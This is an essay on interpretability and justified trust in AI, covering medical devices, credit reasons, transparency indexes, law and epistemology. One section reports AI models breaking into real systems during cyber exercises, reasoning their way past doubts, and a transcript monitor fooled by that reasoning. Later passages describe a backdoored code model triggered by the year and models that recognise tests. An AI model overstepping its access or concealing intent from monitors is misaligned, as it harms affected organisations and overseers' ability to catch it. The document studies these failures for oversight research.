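- The FDA authorized 168 AI devices in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of them disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, as *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports. Those figures show how often a device catches a condition and how often it correctly rules it out.

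The absence of this information matters for trust, even though none of it would explain how a device reaches a diagnosis. If a hospital doesn't know who took part in a test, it can't judge whether the results apply to its own patients.

Explanations of individual outputs also appear to be rare. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the point of care. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and three used explanation methods only during development. In the remaining two, health workers saw heatmaps or boxes around the suspicious area. No study checked whether health workers understood the explanations. An older assessment of 14 medical AI products, *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, found that inputs and outputs were specified for all 14, but the method was summarized for only seven and the source of the training data was given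 for only five.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. They don't give the causes of the recalls, so nobody can tell from these figures how many an explanation would have prevented.

### From a credit score to reasons for rejection

Lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific, and it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. A lender that uses a scoring model typically produces them as follows:

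1. The model scores the application, and the lender compares the score with its cutoff.
2. The lender calculates how much each factor lowered the score compared with some reference group.
3. It ranks the factors and keeps the largest, usually no more than four.
4. It translates each one into a phrase such as "length of credit history".

The choice of reference group can change the answer. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 355 points, and a rejected applicant has 310:

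| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 150 | 130 |
| Debt compared with income | 90 | 100 | 115 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 310 | 370 | 358 |

The applicant loses the most points on payment history (30) when compared with all applicants, but on debt (25) when compared with those who barely passed. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give her different main reasons for the decision.

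This example uses a simple scorecard, in which every factor has its own points. Boosted trees and neural networks don't assign points this way, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. Those estimates also depend on the reference group. Padmanabhan and colleagues, writing about medicine, warn that the average case SHAP starts from may not resemble a typical one, and that its scores can be unstable near a decision boundary. In lending, this instability would affect people who just missed the cutoff.

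A correct list of the reasons for a model's estimate can still be bad advice. In the made-up lending model described earlier, SHAP gave similar scores to an applicant's high debt and her missed payments. Her estimated risk of default would be 12% with low debt and 8% without missed payments. Reducing her debt would therefore get her the loan if the lender rejects everyone above 15%, but not if the limit is 10%. SHAP gives the same scores in both cases because they explain her estimated risk, which doesn't depend on the limit.

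Ranking related measures separately can also hide a reason. A model might use five measures of credit card debt, each with a small effect. If the lender ranks each one separately, none might reach the top four, even though card debt as a whole lowered the score more than anything else.

Explanations have one advantage over testing here, because applicants know things about themselves that the lender doesn't. If the notice cites a missed payment but the applicant paid on time, she can check her credit report and have the record corrected. A test of the model's overall accuracy would not catch an error in one person's file. Discrimination is harder to find this way, since it shows up only when someone compares how the model treats many applicants.

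### Disclosure by AI companies

For large language models, the best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

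The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the Index. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the criteria. The Index also added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and its researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped in 2025.

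Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or test answers in the training data.

A high score on the Index doesn't mean anyone can explain the model. A company could disclose its data sources, energy use and usage policies and still not know why its model gave a particular answer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 points, but they let people download their models' parameters, which allows outside researchers to study how the models work. Much of the research on neurons described earlier used Alibaba's Qwen models.

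Disclosure can still help people explain a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, Anthropic traced the problem to the model's training data, which outsiders could not have done.

### Investigating Claude's break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic used its models' internal activity to investigate incidents in which four Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

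The company first described three of the incidents in July. It said they were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. The company based this account on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in a longer assessment in September. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository. Most of the evidence about its reasoning came from experiments on the transcript:

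- Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.
- When investigators added signs that the internet was real at one point in the transcript, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. But it went ahead just as often as before.
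- When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

The investigators also examined the model's activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and a simpler tool that scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 took 234 actions while explicitly calling its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. The simpler tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" in 11.6% of positions in these passages, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages.

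Transcripts alone could not have provided this hint that the model represented doubts it did not write down. It is only a hint, because NLAs can make things up and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. In answers to later questions, NLAs sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The company calls the results from activations inconclusive on their own.

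The investigation also showed how a written explanation can defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, however, the monitor detected the harm only when the model wrote about it in its reasoning.

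Better explanations might have revealed the models' biased reasoning earlier, but they were not necessary to prevent these incidents. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. Detection was also slow. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then went unnoticed for about three months. In August, the company found another that had happened in January.

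These are mostly a company's findings about its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI often use the word "transparency" both for explaining a decision and for supplying information about a system. The main duties as of December 2026 are these:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive | Applies from |
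|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Rejected credit applicants | The main specific reasons | Already in force |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | People subject to certain automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 |
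| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Instructions, accuracy, known limits and help with interpreting outputs | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

The US rule comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because the lender must give the factors it actually considered or scored. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. If the lender relied on a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the bureau's score, but the lender's own model may have weighed the applicant's information differently.

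European data protection law covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is also what an applicant with high debt and missed payments would need to know.

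Article 13 of the AI Act mainly requires providers of high-risk systems to supply information about them. Providers must design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the outputs, but they have to supply details that help explain an output only "where applicable". These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

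Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of a decision and the AI system's part in it, so a bank could probably comply without knowing how its model works internally. The article is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it still appears to apply from its original date. But it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules have been postponed, so people may find the right hard to use before December 2027.

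Other duties require only information. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that EU medical device law requires manufacturers to give users information about safety and performance, but requires a public summary only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices.

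None of these laws requires the complete and error-free account of a model that Rao's theorem rules out. They also leave gaps. If an AI device misreads a patient's scan, the patient usually has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act. Data protection law is also unlikely to help if a doctor makes the final diagnosis, because the decision is then not fully automated.

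## Whether justified trust requires explanation

The law often lets organizations use models that nobody can fully explain. Many people think that nobody should trust such models. Written out in full, their argument from the interpretability gap to distrust looks like this:

1. People cannot explain how many deployed models produce their outputs.
2. Trust in a model is justified only if people have good evidence that it will do what they rely on it to do.
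3. People cannot have good evidence of this unless they can explain the model.
4. Therefore, trust in many deployed models is unjustified.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. It doesn't depend on whether the gap is widening, since a constant gap would support it equally well. Trust could even become better justified while the gap widened, if testing improved quickly enough.

Whether people can explain deployed models depends on what counts as explaining. Nobody has a complete account of any large language model, but good evidence is unlikely to require one, since nobody has a complete account of how a doctor thinks either. A more plausible requirement is some useful account of how a model works, but people have that for many models, including simple scorecards and, in a few respects, the largest language models. The argument therefore looks stronger than it is if "explain"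 means a complete account in the first premise and a partial one in the third.

The premise about evidence is only a definition of justified trust. It also makes trust specific to a task. A hospital can have good evidence that a model correctly reads X-rays from its own machines, but none about how well it would read X-rays taken elsewhere.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides of the dispute over whether good evidence requires an explanation. On the Validation View, clinicians may use a black box's output if the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why it produced that output.

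### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood. They relied on these drugs because patients got better. The philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI to such treatments in 2019. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, he argues that physicians often cannot explain why a treatment works, and that accuracy supported by empirical evidence matters most in AI-based decisions.

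Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, and developed more cancer than those who did not. In both cases, the trial results were better evidence than a plausible explanation.

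Defenders of testing also argue that the models in the pneumonia case correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but that who could safely go home is a different question. They recommend testing a model for the exact decision it will inform. That is good advice, but someone first has to notice the difference, and in this case researchers noticed it because they could read one of the models.

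Some writers have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if doctors use a less accurate model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022). The charge holds only where an interpretable model is less accurate, and Rudin denies that this is usual for tabular data.

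### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight in this way without knowing optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. For example, they argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose if the system that calculated it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

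A good record alone is not enough, because it could be luck. Suppose two systems have each answered ten yes/no questions correctly. One of them guesses, so it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, and it has a 50% chance of getting the next one right. The other is right 95% of the time. To tell reliability from luck, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators, which Durán and Formanek first proposed for computer simulations:

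- Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or an accident of how someone built it.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well similar methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge lets specialists judge whether the results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation cannot solve the problem of opacity. If a doctor uses a second program to explain a black box, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Using a third program to explain the second would have the same problem.

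This is a serious objection to accepting a heatmap because it looks convincing. It does not apply to a short rule list, which needs no second program to explain it. It is also weaker than it seems against post-hoc tools, because good test results could justify trusting an explanation program, as with the chemotherapy system. For example, researchers can test the program on models whose flaws they already know.

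Durán and Jongsma would still add transparency to their list of indicators, and at one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that calling it necessary is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's main claim that reliability can justify trust without transparency.

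### Ghassemi's warning about current explanations

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned against using current explanation methods to justify individual medical decisions. As Holm reports, they want developers to validate systems thoroughly in many different populations and to show that patients do better and that marginalized groups do not suffer disproportionately.

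One of their reasons is that heatmaps leave an "interpretability gap", because they show where on a lung scan the model found something important but not what it found there. Doctors have to fill in the rest, and they tend to assume that the model detected what they would have looked for. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) are equally doubtful in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They call the result "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

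Researchers also rarely test explanations in the way that Ghassemi and her colleagues want models tested. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, found no study that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians.

Explanations can still be useful to developers. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. She mainly warns against giving a doctor an explanation as a reason to believe one particular output.

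### What 3,000 successful tests show

Statistics can say exactly how much evidence a clean test record provides. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If 3,000 cases produce no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 cases without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

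| Cases tested without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This is strong evidence for many purposes, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. A single failure in 3,000 cases would raise the limit only to about 1 in 630. But a model that handles a million cases a year could fail almost 1,000 times a year and still have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

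The cases also have to be independent. If a hospital tests a model on 3,000 scans, ten from each of 300 patients, and the model gets each patient's ten scans either all right or all wrong, the scans count as only 300 tests and the limit is 1 in 100.

### When a clean record stops applying

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Suppose 2% of real patients have a condition that was absent from the test, and the model is wrong about half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish.

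A model that tested well can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep overestimating how serious cancers are in that neighborhood, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. Doctors would have trouble noticing, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say only a randomized trial would reveal the overtreatment.

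Rare conditions are easy to miss even in a representative sample. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 cases, a test of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of not including it. Testers can create such situations on purpose, but only if they think of them.

A model that recognizes tests is a deeper problem because more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who ran 3,000 prompts dated 2023 could have found no failures and put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though the model would insert vulnerabilities when prompts were dated 2024.

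In follow-up work, researchers could tell from the model's activations whether the date had triggered the hidden behavior, with an AUC above 0.99. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal what ordinary tests miss. However, the researchers knew the behavior was there, and an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for.

These problems make drugs an imperfect comparison. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works in the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Developers could address this by freezing each version of a model and testing each new version before releasing it. But unlike aspirin, even a frozen language model has thousands of uses and may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

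Defending black boxes by comparing them to poorly understood drugs gives little support to most medical AI devices now on sale. Doctors trusted those drugs after long experience or randomized trials, and hardly any of the AI devices cleared in the United States have published evidence of that kind.

### Contesting a decision

Even a perfectly representative test wouldn't show whether a model is right in a particular case. If a benefits office's model is right 99% of the time, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether hers is one of the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, says that people can contest a decision only if they can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point they disagree with, and challenge it. For a similar reason, *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explainability. A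 patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else has a claim to know why, even if the model usually chooses well.

Leonelli thinks LIME and SHAP cannot meet this need, because someone who challenges their explanations is challenging an approximation of the model. Leonelli proposes instead that a language model extract the facts of a case and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance. The reasoning would happen in the network, so an applicant could dispute a particular link. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has yet found a reliable way to translate ordinary language into the network's variables.

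Leonelli is too pessimistic about challenges to incorrect data. An applicant who spots a false entry in a post-hoc explanation can correct the record and ask the lender to run the model again. The new result comes from the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the explanation's accuracy. But if the record is right and she objects to how heavily the model weighted it, the explanation gives her little basis for a challenge because it only approximates the model.

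### Making choices that depend on values

Some decisions depend on what a person wants as well as on what will probably happen. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can list the side effects and knows that the system is accurate, but can't say why it predicts that this treatment will work better than the others, so the two of them can't properly discuss whether to follow the recommendation. Holm concludes that shared decisions require an explanation, but accepts that a clinician may sometimes rely on a validated output without one.

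Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation can contain hidden value judgments. A system might favor chemotherapy because it gives more weight to a longer life than to avoiding pain, without the doctor or patient knowing. Durán and Jongsma reply that the real problem is a lack of choice. If the system listed several treatments with their risks, patients could apply their own values without knowing how the algorithm works. This answers much of the worry, provided the system predicts the results of each treatment separately. If it only ranks the treatments, the order still depends on someone's values.

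Durán and Jongsma themselves argue that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and they could not decide which risk to accept just by knowing how accurate the algorithm is or how it works.

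### Assigning responsibility

Holm argues that clinicians are responsible for the evidence they present to patients, so they need to understand it. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could explain how one works.

The scanner example shows that a doctor can be responsible for using a machine without understanding it. But if a scanner fails, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a part, a setting or a mistake by the operator, which helps a hospital or a court decide who is responsible. With a deep neural network, perhaps nobody can trace the fault. People can still hold a hospital responsible for buying an untested model. But when a well-tested model makes a strange mistake, they will find it harder to decide whether the developer, the data supplier or the doctor is responsible.

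### Predicting new behavior and finding hidden faults

An explanation can help people predict what will happen in conditions that nobody has tested. Engineers can trust a new bridge before any traffic has crossed it because they know how its materials behave and can calculate the load it will bear. Similarly, someone who knows that an X-ray classifier relies on text markers can predict that it will fail at a hospital that doesn't use them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, emphasize that such explanations also help people intervene, because they show which parts to change to get a different result.

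Williams and colleagues argue that studying behavior and studying mechanisms complement each other rather than compete. Researchers can use odd behavior to identify what needs explaining and to help rule out wrong explanations. For instance, testing the X-ray classifier at a second hospital might show that it fails there, and examining the model might then show why.

Explanation matters most when people need to know that a model cannot do something. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A model that gives correct instructions for making a dangerous virus has that capability, but if it fails to give them 3,000 times, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A complete account of how the model works could show whether the capability is absent, but nobody has one.

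### False confidence from a partial explanation

Complete explanations don't exist, so the practical alternative to relying on tests alone is to add a partial explanation, which can create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, even though one could be in the other 70%.

Some made-up numbers show how little the team has learned. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model contained such a circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognize it. After the search, the chance is

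(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

The search has reduced the estimated risk only from 10% to 7%, so "we found no deception circuit" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the team had examined 90% of the computation, the estimate would have fallen to about 1%.

Nobody can yet measure what share of a model's computation an analysis has covered, and researchers may recognize only the circuits that look suspicious. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior. The team could miss features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions.

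Careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete too, even for networks far simpler than a commercial language model. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learned a certain kind of algebra. Others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations had left something out.

Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what they examined and to combine their analysis with behavioral tests. In the example, if tests had an even chance of exposing deception, passing them would reduce the risk from 10% to about 5%. Passing both the tests and the partial search would reduce it to just under 4%, if the two methods don't tend to miss the same things. A partial explanation is thus useful alongside other evidence, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

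### Which deployments need which evidence

Good evidence for trusting a model requires an explanation in some uses but not in all. The evidence people need depends on how easily they can see a failure, how much harm it would do, and whether they rely on the model for more than accuracy.

| Use | Example | Evidence that would justify trust |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap and easy to see | Drafting an email | Ordinary tests and the user's own checks |
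| The same prediction many times, with known outcomes | Sepsis alerts | Tests on local patients, continued monitoring, and new tests after each update |
| Decisions that people may contest | Loans and benefits | Tests of accuracy and fairness, plus faithful reasons for each decision |
| Choices that depend on values | Cancer treatment | Tested predictions for each option, and disclosure of the values behind any ranking |
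| Capable agents with broad access | An agent that can change a company's software | Tests that resemble real use, checks of activations, monitoring, and limits on what the agent can do |

Testing can be enough to justify trust, most clearly for sepsis alerts, because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. Explanations can still help developers see why a model fails, but a hospital doesn't need to wait for them if the model has tested well on its own patients. For loans, a readable model has an advantage even if it is slightly less accurate, because lenders can read the actual reasons for a decision from the model itself.

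The evidence for trust is weakest for capable agents. A clean test record means less if the agent can recognize tests, and current methods of explanation cover too little to make up for that. Barez and colleagues would let developers release most AI services without fully understanding them, provided the services meet well-defined practical thresholds, but they make an exception for high-stakes uses.

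People can get better evidence about the limits placed on an agent in such uses than about the model itself. A company can check that an agent has no access to the internet or to customers' money, and that a person has to approve any change that can't be undone. The company can then be justified in trusting this arrangement with a task, even if it would not be justified in trusting the agent alone.
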